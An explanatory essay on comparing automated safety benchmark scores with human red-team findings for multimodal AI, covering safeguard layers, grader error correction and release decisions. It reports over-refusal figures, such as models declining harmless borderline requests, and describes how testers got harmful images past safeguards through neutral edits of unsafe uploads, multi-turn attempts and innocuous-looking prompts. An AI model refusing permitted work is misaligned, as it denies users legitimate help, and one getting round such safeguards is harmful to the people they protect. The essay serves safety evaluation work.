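# Reconciling automated safety scores with human red-team findings in multimodal AI

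## What a safety score and a red-team finding are

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than text, such as images, audio or video. Examples include ChatGPT's image generator and chat models that answer questions about photographs. Before releasing such a model, a developer usually wants to know how easily people could get harmful output from it, and has two main ways to find out. One is to run a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed scoring rule, and compute a safety score. The other is human red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model produce harmful output and report what they find. A red-team finding is a documented case or pattern of harmful behaviour, with some account of how severe it is and how to reproduce it.

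CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares benchmarking to an exam with standard questions and describes red teaming as an attempt to break a model's guardrails. It stresses that both are proxies. Nobody can measure in advance how much harm a model will do after its public release, so developers measure something related and estimate the harm from that.

Outsiders learn about these tests mostly from system cards, which are developers' published reports on a model's safety tests and safeguards. Some developers call them model cards. They are the main public record because the developer holds the unreleased model, the test prompts and the testers' reports, and chooses how much to publish. Independent comparison is patchy. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran the same five text-only benchmarks on 24 language models because developers' reports covered a narrow and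 idiosyncratic selection of benchmarks.

### One request through the safeguards

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a politician to ChatGPT and asks it to make a convincing fake. The safeguard stack determines whether the fake appears. This stack includes all the layers that can stop a harmful output: the model's own refusals, prompt filters and output filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the order in which they act.

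A language model first checks the request and, if it breaks policy, refuses it before it reaches the image generator. If the request passes, a separate safety model that can process both images and text monitors everything sent to the generator. It considers the photograph and the instruction together, since a harmless photograph and a mild-sounding instruction can add up to a malicious edit. If the monitor flags anything, generation stops. Otherwise, the generator makes the picture, and the monitor inspects it before the user sees it.

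OpenAI's automated test covers the model and its safeguards together. The company ran prompts it had written to produce forbidden images and sorted the results into three groups: the system made a harmless image, the safeguards blocked a harmful one, or a harmful one would have reached the user. Only the last group counts as failure. OpenAI cautions that it chose hard prompts, so the percentages do not show how often such requests occur in ordinary use.

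A human tester sees what a user sees, such as a refusal, an error message or a picture, and often cannot tell which layer of the system produced it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* when they sent image-editing requests to four systems. Alibaba's commercial service answered some requests with only an error code, and the researchers counted these as blocks without knowing what had caused them. A human tester's advantage is being able to think about a response and then try something else.

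Red-team findings also depend on which version of the system testers get. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, distinguish four levels of access, from an early snapshot with no safeguards to the finished product. Testing the snapshot shows what the model is capable of, but the failures found may no longer occur by launch. Testing the finished product shows exactly what users get, but by then they already have it. It is therefore hard to interpret a finding or a score without knowing which version was tested.

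### From harm policy to average

CSR-Bench (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example of a benchmark for chat models that take a picture and a question and answer in text. It contains 7,405 image–text pairs covering 61 types of problem, and 1,087 of those pairs deal with safety in the narrow sense.

The work starts with a harm policy, a list of what counts as bad behaviour. For safety, Liu and colleagues grouped 27 types of risk under three headings: giving practical help with something harmful, failing to notice a hazard, and leaking private information visible in the picture.

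The researchers wanted prompts that pair a harmless picture with a harmless question and are dangerous only in combination. Only 40 of roughly 80,000 samples in one earlier dataset passed this filter, so they had a model rewrite other samples and also generated new scenes of everyday danger, such as household chemicals that should not mix. From the rewritten material, they kept only pairs that drew an unsafe or controversial answer from one particular model. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but the resulting failure rate is measured on prompts chosen because a model had failed on them.

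Next, the researchers collected answers from 16 models, with sampling randomness set to zero. An automated grader, which is a model or classifier that labels outputs as safe or unsafe in place of a person, marked each answer. The grader was GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model working from written criteria. On a sample, its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of human annotators.

The last step is an average. If $s_i$ is 1 when the grader accepts the answer to prompt $i$ and 0 when it does not, the score over $N$ prompts is

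$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

The formula is trivial, but a lot hides in the choice of the $N$ prompts. Here are two of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, with the percentage of acceptable answers under each heading:

| Model | Practical help with harm | Unnoticed hazards | Private information | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (Alibaba) | 61.4 | 75.3 | 83.3 | 70.3 |
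| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 40.5 | 82.9 | 71.1 | 66.6 |

Qwen ranks ahead of Gemini on the reported average, but that average is not the plain mean of the three columns, so columns with more prompts evidently count for more. A benchmark with enough extra hazard prompts would have put Gemini ahead, even if neither model had changed.

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score, so a safety score also needs to be paired with a measure of over-refusal, which means declining a request that the developer's policy allows. Qwen3-VL-8B ranked first of the 16 models on safety but last on over-refusal, giving a normal answer to only 63.1% of requests that look alarming but are harmless in context. The *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) likewise reports separate figures for policy-violating output and needless refusals.

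There is no settled way to do any of this. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST called for comments on a draft guide for language models and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The comment period ran until March 2026.

### A human exercise, from brief to severity rating

*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who do red teaming, divides the work into four linked steps: guessing at the risks, designing tests, running the attacks and proposing fixes. The first step produces a threat model, which lists the harms, attackers and settings a test is meant to cover. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the question to settle is "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The answer determines whom to recruit. OpenAI's priorities for GPT-4 included natural science and cybersecurity, while experience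 with misinformation and biased imagery mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

The testers then get a brief, which may tell them to explore freely or may name the areas to attack and the format for reporting. The wording can affect the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found thirteen ways instructions differ. They then gave an AI attacker 45 versions of a brief, held the rest of the set-up constant and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Briefs that named the risk very broadly or very precisely drew out more harm than briefs in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the brief included examples and less often when it explicitly defined harm. The testers in this experiment were simulated and people may react differently, though all five original templates for the briefs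 came from exercises with human testers.

In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) ran a red-team exercise on image generators with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India. The 524 contributors, mostly students, began with workshops on AI safety and brainstormed about local symbols that a model might get wrong. They then wrote prompts, and each prompt returned twelve pictures from several models whose names the interface hid. To submit a harmful picture, a tester had to add four annotations, including the kind of attack and the harm present, and university staff checked the submissions. The project collected 26,139 prompt-picture pairs. In one brainstorming session, participants in Nigeria flagged a picture of a cat's eye as harmful because of the local association between cats and witchcraft, an example that a benchmark author elsewhere would be unlikely to think of.

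Testers of chat models rarely stop at one prompt. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a text-only study, twenty people made 82 attempts to get harmful output from a language model. The attempts averaged 6.7 conversation turns, and the longest took 26. A benchmark that sends one prompt and grades one answer cannot detect a failure that first appears at turn seven. Fifty-two attempts succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce an output judged harmful. Here it was 63%, or about 80% if the ambiguous attempts count as successes.

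Testers finish by writing up what they found. OpenAI typically asks its testers for the prompt and output or the whole conversation, the category of harm, a risk level on a scale such as low, medium or high, and notes on how they arrived at it. The risk level is thus one person's reasoned judgement. The developer still has to decide whether the case breaks an existing policy, and sometimes no policy fits. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model occasionally began imitating the user's voice, which led OpenAI to build a safeguard and a new automated test.

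In automated red teaming, a model or program searches for failures, usually with an automated grader judging success. Developers often combine human and automated red teaming, with people finding the first examples and software generating variations.

### What each can establish

A safety score estimates a rate over a chosen set of prompts, while a red-team finding shows that a failure exists and how bad it is. Suppose a model fails on ten of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts, for a score of 99%, and a red-teamer then finds an eleventh failure. Adding it to the set lowers the score to 98.9%, a change too small to notice. The drop would be the same even if the eleventh failure were worse than the other ten together, because the average gives a rude cartoon and a usable forgery the same weight.

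Findings have the opposite weakness. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on their work at Microsoft to point out that when a prompt elicits something harmful, testers still don't know how likely it is to do so again or why it worked, and often don't know whether everyone would call the result harmful. One picture of a male boss would have told them very little about whether an image generator stereotyped office workers by gender, so they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand to measure how often it did.

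When a red team finds no failures, the result is even harder to interpret, because the system may be robust or the testers may have been asked to look elsewhere. The difference depends on coverage, the share of real failure types that a test method can find. A benchmark covers only the harms on its list, and Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks cannot deal with new kinds of harm because they measure "preexisting notions". Human testers can go beyond the list, but Feffer and colleagues conclude that their coverage is also "a design decision rather than a discovery".

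So the results of each method can be useful in the other. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, Microsoft's weekly red-team sprints did not replace large-scale measurement, but they supplied seed examples for test sets. Official guidance still tends to treat the methods separately. For example, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing from the scope of its best-practice document on evaluations.

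### Why pictures make both harder

Asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but dangerous if the food has spoiled, while asking for a description of the spoiled dish is harmless (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*). In an example from *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), the picture shows a railing at the edge of a drop, and changing "behind" to "beyond" makes a question about where to stand unsafe. A filter that checks only the text or only the image will miss such cases.

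Zhang and colleagues audited five public image-and-text safety benchmarks and found that each allowed a shortcut. In one, a simple classifier separated the safe pictures from the unsafe ones perfectly using only colour statistics. The researchers then paired the same photograph with both harmless and harmful requests, so that the picture gave no clue. A classifier could still rely on the wording. With a blank grey canvas in place of the photograph, it scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high score on a test of this kind may show only that a model reacts to alarming words or pictures.

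Liu and colleagues tried to check for this by rewriting each picture and question as a single sentence with the same meaning. Twelve of the 13 models they compared did worse on safety with the picture than with the sentence. A text-only score is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave when given images.

Output can also be harmful in two ways. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates output that is harmful in itself from output that is harmful only in light of the request. A neutral question about a medical rescue might produce a graphic depiction of wounds, which is harmful in itself. An instruction to disconnect the red wire sounds innocent unless the reader knows that the equipment carries high voltage. The paper's benchmark passes a response only if it is safe in both respects, so the grader has to judge the response once by itself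 and once against the intent behind the request.

When a system edits images, the harmful content can also be in the uploaded picture. Yang and colleagues paired safe and unsafe pictures with identical instructions. Older image models from Google and OpenAI blocked 87.1% and 81.6% of the openly harmful instructions, but only 24.2% and 22.4% of neutral ones, such as improving the quality, when the picture was unsafe. The researchers admit that it is debatable whether a system should refuse to brighten a violent photograph, and they recorded only whether the system complied, without judging the picture it returned. A human tester would have looked at the returned picture, but would first have had to think of uploading the unsafe one, and there are far more ways to combine and order pictures and instructions than any team can work through by hand.

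## How agreement between the two can be measured

Someone who asks whether a safety score and a red team agree could be asking any of five questions:

1. Do a person and the automated grader give the same verdict on a particular output?
2. Do both methods arrive at about the same failure rate for a category of harm?
3. Do they put models in the same order?
4. Do they find the same types of failure?
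5. Do they lead to the same decision about release?

Two methods can agree on one of these and disagree on another. In a hypothetical example, a developer runs 1,000 prompts asking for forged photographs of politicians through an image generator. An automated grader flags 30 of the pictures (3%) as harmful, so the developer reports a safety score of 97%. A red-teamer then spends an afternoon with the same system and produces a usable forgery. The two results are compatible, even though they seem to conflict.

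### The verdict on one output

Suppose people review all 1,000 pictures and judge 29 of them harmful. The grader flags 20 of those 29, along with ten harmless pictures. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful pictures that it flags, is about 70%. Its specificity, the share of harmless pictures that it does not flag, is about 99%.

The grader and the people agree on 981 of the 1,000 pictures. That sounds excellent, but a grader that never flagged anything would agree with them on 971. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, allows for this:

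$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.981, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each flagged pictures at random at its own rate. They would both flag a picture 0.03 × 0.029 of the time and both pass it 0.97 × 0.971 of the time, which adds up to 0.943. Kappa is then about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, which is the score of the grader that never flags anything.

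Kappa also depends on how common harm is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, this grader would get a kappa of 0.75 on a test where 30% of outputs are harmful, and 0.37 where 0.5% are. A kappa measured on a benchmark full of successful attacks is therefore a poor guide to how the grader will do on a system that rarely fails, so it is more useful to publish sensitivity and specificity.

### The failure rate

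The grader flagged 30 pictures and the people flagged 29. Their rates are almost the same because the grader's false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, but they disagree about 19 individual pictures.

Normally nobody labels every output by hand. People label a smaller calibration set, the developer uses it to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and then works backwards from the flagged share $q$ to the true rate $p$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the short derivation. Flags come from harmful outputs that the grader catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

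$$q = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example this is (0.03 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.02 / 0.69, which is about 2.9%.

The correction barely changed the number because the share of harmful outputs happened to be close to 3.2%, the rate at which this grader's two kinds of error cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out when the raw figure is too high or too low. If 20% of outputs were harmful, this grader would flag only 14.8%. If 0.5% were harmful, it would flag 1.3%, and about three out of four flags would be false alarms.

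When harm is rare, the corrected rate depends mostly on the grader's specificity. If specificity were 98% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would fall from 2.9% to 1.5%. At 97% it would be zero, and below that the formula gives a negative rate, which is a sign that the grader's accuracy was estimated incorrectly.

The developer can only estimate the grader's specificity from a calibration set of human-labelled outputs. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for 30 flags in 1,000 outputs runs from about 2.1% to 4.3%, but it is valid only if the grader makes no errors. Lee and colleagues give an interval that also includes the uncertainty from the calibration set. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless outputs in that set, it runs from zero to about 5.3%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so having people label more harmless outputs would help much more than running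 more prompts. In this case, the developer would have done better to skip the grader and have people label 400 randomly chosen outputs, which would give an interval only about three percentage points wide. A grader is worth using only under certain conditions, which Lee and colleagues identify.

Weak graders make this worse. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected rate grows with $1/J^2$, where $J$ is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The example's grader has a $J$ of 0.69, which roughly doubles the variance, while a $J$ of 0.3 would multiply it by eleven.

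### Many tries at a low rate

The red-teamer's forgery is not surprising at a failure rate of 2.9%. If each try fails safely with probability $1 - p$, the chance of at least one harmful output in $k$ independent tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The chance of at least one failure in 50 tries is 1 − 0.971⁵⁰, or about 77%. Twenty-four tries are enough for an even chance. So a 97% score and a quick human success can come from the same failure rate, with the first reported per try and the second per session.

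Published research mixes up these two ways of counting. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-only study that reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack got 392 tries at each request and counted as a success if any of them worked, while the older one got a single graded answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that repeating a set of plain requests 50 times produced a success rate of 83% on one model. The best of 17 purpose-built attacks had reached 88%, though with a different grader.

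The formula has two weak points. The first is that $p$ is an average. A rate of 2.9% could mean that every prompt produces a harmful picture 2.9% of the time, or that 2.9% of prompts always do and the rest never do. If a randomly chosen prompt is repeated 50 times, the chance of at least one harmful picture is 77% in the first case but still 2.9% in the second. Real models lie in between. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the sampling settings of two chat models and found that the average success rate on one try mostly stayed near 20%. Under some settings, however, the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose considerably, because more prompts had moved from practically no chance of success to a small one.

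Ordinary capability tests show a similar pattern. In NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, but their results varied in ways the averages don't show. On one set, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On the other set, the questions were more alike in difficulty, and the models' answers to the same question varied more.

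The other weak point is the assumption that attempts are independent, because human testers adapt as they go. Suppose all the failures in the example come from a tenth of the prompts, which produce harmful pictures 29% of the time. The average is still 2.9%, but a tester who finds that tenth has an 82% chance of getting a harmful picture within five tries. A tester who uses all 50 prompts to reword one bad idea has made far fewer than 50 independent attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start from scratch.

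Benchmarks have a milder version of the same problem, because they often contain many prompts written from one template. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by $1 + (m - 1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the developer's 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones.

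The 77% therefore works best as a rough check on whether two results can both be true. A success somewhere in 50 tries is consistent with a rate of 2.9%, but a success within the first two would have a probability of about 6% at that rate. In that case, I would be inclined to look for a weak spot hidden by the benchmark's average.

### When nobody finds a failure

Now suppose the red-teamer makes 50 tries and gets nothing. At a true rate of 2.9% this happens 23% of the time, so it hardly contradicts the benchmark. To see what a clean result does rule out, find the rate at which it would happen only 5% of the time, by setting $(1 - p)^n = 0.05$. For reasonably large $n$ the answer is close to

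$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Fifty tries with no harmful output give a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the rate of harmful output, which is twice the rate measured on the benchmark. Kaur, who works for a security company's research arm, applies the rule to the sizes of well-known text benchmarks. The upper bound is 0.57%, or one in 174, if none of 520 prompts produces harmful output, and 0.14% if none of 2,100 does.

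These bounds are adequate for common harms but not for rare ones. If a model produces a catastrophic output once in 10,000 prompts, a 520-prompt benchmark will miss it about 95% of the time. A developer would need nearly 30,000 independent prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The bound also covers only prompts like the ones in the test. Kaur compared two text benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. As Kaur concedes, this shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary traffic. The benchmarks might still resemble what attackers send, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with.

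### The order of models

A benchmark can rank two models wrongly even if its prompts are fine. Suppose a second image generator is flagged on 3.5% of outputs, which makes it look slightly worse than the first. The grader wrongly flags more safe outputs in this generator's style, so its specificity is 98% rather than 99%. The corrected rate is then 2.2%, which makes the second generator better than the first. A developer who reused the first model's 99% would get 3.6% and keep the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that applying one calibration set to several models can reverse a comparison.

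Checking the grader's overall accuracy on each model is not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two models both fail half the time and the grader judges 80% of each model's outputs correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, so on average it reports failure rates of 60% and 46%.

Small differences in score may also come from the choice of questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 may be no better. NIST distinguishes between accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ clearly on the benchmark questions but not on the wider population, which is usually what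 a buyer or regulator cares about.

A deeper problem is that the score may not measure a single thing. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, the text-only suite described earlier, whose latest release covers 81 models. Four of its datasets seem to measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, average pass rates were between 92% and 94%, so they barely distinguish the models. That leaves the fourth, HarmBench, to distinguish them, and a quarter of its 400 prompts ask for copyrighted text.

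If a single tendency to refuse explained the HarmBench results, one number per model should predict which prompts the model passes about as well as several numbers would. Stewart and colleagues held out a fifth of the results and predicted them both ways. Using three numbers per model, one each for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and copyright requests, gave better predictions every time. According to them, copyright requests differ because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, which has little to do with refusing dangerous requests.

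The researchers then compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated refusal ability. The two groups still performed differently on 13 prompts, but on only one when the three kinds of request were scored separately. The researchers say this does not rule out real differences between the developers, and both groups were small. But it does make the overall ranking hard to use. A red team that tries to get weapons advice and a benchmark made up of a quarter copyright requests could rank the same two models in opposite orders without either being wrong.

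Sometimes the prompts do not test the harm they are supposed to. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that another study had labelled as violating OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. The other study had reported attack success rates above 80% on this category. A model that answers a harmless question has not failed, and correcting for grader error will not help if the grader and the benchmark use the same bad definition of harm.

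Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only predefined risks and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues describe a chain of substitutions, from safety to a set of prompts, then to the model's outputs, and finally to a number. A reduction in that number may therefore not bring a proportional reduction in harm.

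### The types of failure found

Suppose the developer now runs both methods for a month and sorts the findings by type of failure. The red team found 40 types and the automated search found 60, but only 12 appear on both lists. This poor agreement suggests that many more types remain undiscovered.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same capture-recapture estimate for failure types is

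$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of types each method found and $m$ is the number both found. The automated search rediscovered 12 of the red team's 40 types, or 30%. If it finds 30% of everything, then its 60 types are 30% of about 200. The two methods together have found 88, so 112 would remain.

The estimate is shaky even if its assumptions hold. An overlap of eight would give a total of 300, while an overlap of 16 would give 150. Merging or splitting a few categories could easily change the overlap that much, since people have to decide when two failures are of the same type.

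Worse, the formula works only if finding a type by one method makes it no more or less likely that the other will find it too, and red teams and automated searches tend to look in different places. Suppose 40 types appear in response to single prompts. People find 20 of them and the software finds 24, with the expected overlap of 12. People also find 20 types that emerge only in long conversations, which the software never holds, and the software finds 36 that depend on wordings no person would think of. People have then found 40 types and the software 60, with 12 in common, so the formula gives an estimate of 200. If there are no other types, the true total is 96, less than half the estimate.

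The estimate can also be too low when both methods find the obvious failures. Suppose there are 30 obvious types and 500 obscure ones. People find 15 of the obvious types and 25 of the obscure ones, while the software finds 20 and 40. The expected overlap is 10 plus 2, which is again 12, but the true total is 530. The same three counts are therefore compatible with 96 types or 530, and neither figure includes failures that both methods cannot find. I would treat the estimate of 200 as a reason to keep looking and would not put it in a system card.

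A newer approach estimates the probability that the next output will show a type of failure nobody has seen yet. The classic estimate, known as Good–Turing, is the share of outputs so far that showed a failure type seen exactly once. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt this estimate so that a developer can check it after every test and stop when it is low enough. Their confidence interval remains valid when the developer uses the results to decide when to stop, which would invalidate an ordinary interval.

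One test of the method used records of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 types. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new type of failure in the next session was below 10%. A version that let an automated grader do most of the labelling needed only 896 human labels, but 8,943 sessions. Both versions require many sessions for a fairly modest assurance, and rare failures can still be severe.

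The method also requires test cases drawn from real use, or from a source whose relation to real use is known. Red-team prompts rarely qualify, because testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. The developer in the example could apply the method to a sample of ordinary requests, but would have to exclude the red team's 40 types from the calculation.

### The decision about release

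Even when two people agree on all the rates and types, they can reach different conclusions about release because they disagree about how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator initially thinks a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%, and considers releasing the riskier model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs 915 prompts without a failure before approving release. If the two possible rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the regulator needs 92,097.

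A single failure can support both the benchmark's owner and the red team. At a failure rate of 1%, a 520-prompt benchmark should produce about five failures, so seeing only one favors the lower rate by a factor of about seven. But if that one failure is a working recipe for something terrible, the average rate is irrelevant. The two sides may agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether to release the model.

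When a red team fails to break a model, the strength of that evidence depends on how well the team distinguishes acceptable models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a particular model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team also broke 85% of acceptable models, the same result would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Developers could measure the 90% rate by having the team test a model known to be unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers break them.

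### What evaluators should report

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. System cards can be ambiguous. Kaur discusses the Claude 2 system card, which reported that the model, an older text model from Anthropic, gave harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and nobody outside the company can work out what share of those were harmful, which is the rate users would want to know because they receive individual responses.

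*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before choosing a benchmark, and to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation encourages people to measure whatever a machine can easily score. ISED wants almost all evaluations to include confidence intervals, and wants evaluators to disclose any ties to the developer and how far people checked the grader.

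NIST recommends that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and what assumptions they have made. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends testing both ordinary use and deliberate attacks. It also recommends trying several wordings of each prompt, because small changes can shift a score substantially.

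Most of this concerns one method at a time. NIST's ARIA 0.1 pilot combines different types of test data, but NIST is still developing ways to carry the uncertainty in each type through to the combined result. The NAAIMES document does not cover the interpretation of results, so developers will find no advice there on how to weigh a 97% automated score against a red-team finding such as a forged photograph.

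## Automated graders compared with human judges

To correct a safety score for the grader's mistakes, a developer has to know how the grader's labels compare with people's. Published results for multimodal models vary widely. In one test, a grader agreed closely with people (kappa of 0.89). In another, some models missed more than a third of the unsafe examples, while others flagged most of the examples they received. Much of this variation comes from what researchers gave the grader and which examples they asked people to label.

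### Harm that exists only in the combination

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built at Apple from 8,187 pairs of a real picture and a text. In many pairs, only the combination is harmful. For example, a photograph of a rooftop with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like" hints at suicide. Human experts labelled the picture alone, the text alone and then the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe, with three annotations for each sample. Borderline material touches on a harmful subject without malicious intent, as in an educational question about a historical event, and a model should answer it helpfully.

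The picture, the text and the pair each get one of three labels (safe, borderline or unsafe), which allows 27 patterns. Ten never occurred in practice, some of them because an unsafe text makes the whole pair unsafe. When the picture, the text and the pair were all unsafe, models labelled the pair correctly about 90% of the time. When only the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%. Models also tended to call a pair unsafe if either part was unsafe, even when people had judged the pair safe or borderline. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had labelled both the picture and the text correctly, so better image recognition alone would not have fixed those errors.

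Palaskar and colleagues also asked a simpler question, whether a pair was unsafe or not, and counted borderline pairs as safe. They report accuracy and F1, a measure that combines the share of unsafe pairs a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Since 2,689 of the pairs were unsafe, these two figures are enough to work out roughly which mistakes each model made:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Unsafe pairs flagged | Other pairs wrongly flagged |
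|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 54.1% | 92% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 67.3% | 64.1% | 89% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 74.6% | 82% | 19% |
| o1 | 83.0% | 70.7% | 62% | 7% |

GPT-4o was less accurate than a program that called every pair safe, which would have been right 67% of the time. OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy of the 17 models tested, yet it missed more than a third of the unsafe pairs. Human judges rated 33% of this set unsafe, while GPT-4o would report 79% and o1 would report 25%. A developer who switched from GPT-4o to o1 would see a much lower unsafe rate without having changed the system. These models are all more than a year old and newer ones may do better, but published scores from 2024 and 2025 often relied on graders of this generation.

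Benchmarks that contain only unsafe requests cannot show whether a model wrongly flags safe ones. GLM-4.1V, an open-weight model, correctly labelled 99.5% of the prompts in one such benchmark but only 40.8% of the pairs in VLSU.

VLSU's labelling task most resembles prompt filtering, because the models were labelling requests. Palaskar and colleagues also tested how two models answered those requests. When they instructed Gemini 1.5 to be harmless, it refused 90.8% of unsafe requests but also 62.4% of borderline ones. When they instructed it to be helpful, it refused only 10.4% of borderline requests, but also only 53.9% of unsafe ones. They conclude that the instruction mainly shifted the model's threshold for refusing. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B did worse on both counts with the helpful instruction, refusing more borderline requests and fewer unsafe ones. GPT-4o graded these answers. It had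 done badly on the labelling task, but recognising a refusal is presumably easier.

### Harmful pictures that classifiers passed

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports an early measurement for generated pictures, from a public competition held in 2023. Participants looked for innocent-looking prompts that made DALL-E 2 or one of four versions of Stable Diffusion produce something harmful. Eighty-eight people submitted 1,518 prompt-picture pairs. Five professional safety raters checked each pair, and a picture counted as unsafe unless at least three of them called it safe. For the automated verdict, seven image classifiers trained on different harms scored each picture, and it counted as unsafe if any of them put the probability of harm above 50%.

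| | Classifiers: safe | Classifiers: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 25.7% | 3.7% |
| People: unsafe | 9.9% | 60.6% |

This gives a kappa of about 0.69. The pictures that the classifiers missed made up 9.9% of the whole sample and 14% of those that people judged unsafe, even though a flag from any one of the seven classifiers would have been enough. Quaye and colleagues suggest that these pictures may have been too unlike the classifiers' training data, or harmful in ways too subtle for them to detect. The 14% does not apply to ordinary output, because participants had already picked out every picture in the sample as harmful.

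The text classifiers did much worse on the prompts. They flagged fewer than a third of the prompts that people judged unsafe, and 87% of the ones they missed had produced an unsafe picture. This comparison may be a little unfair to the classifiers, because the raters assessed the prompt and the picture in the same task, and the picture may have influenced their judgment of the prompt.

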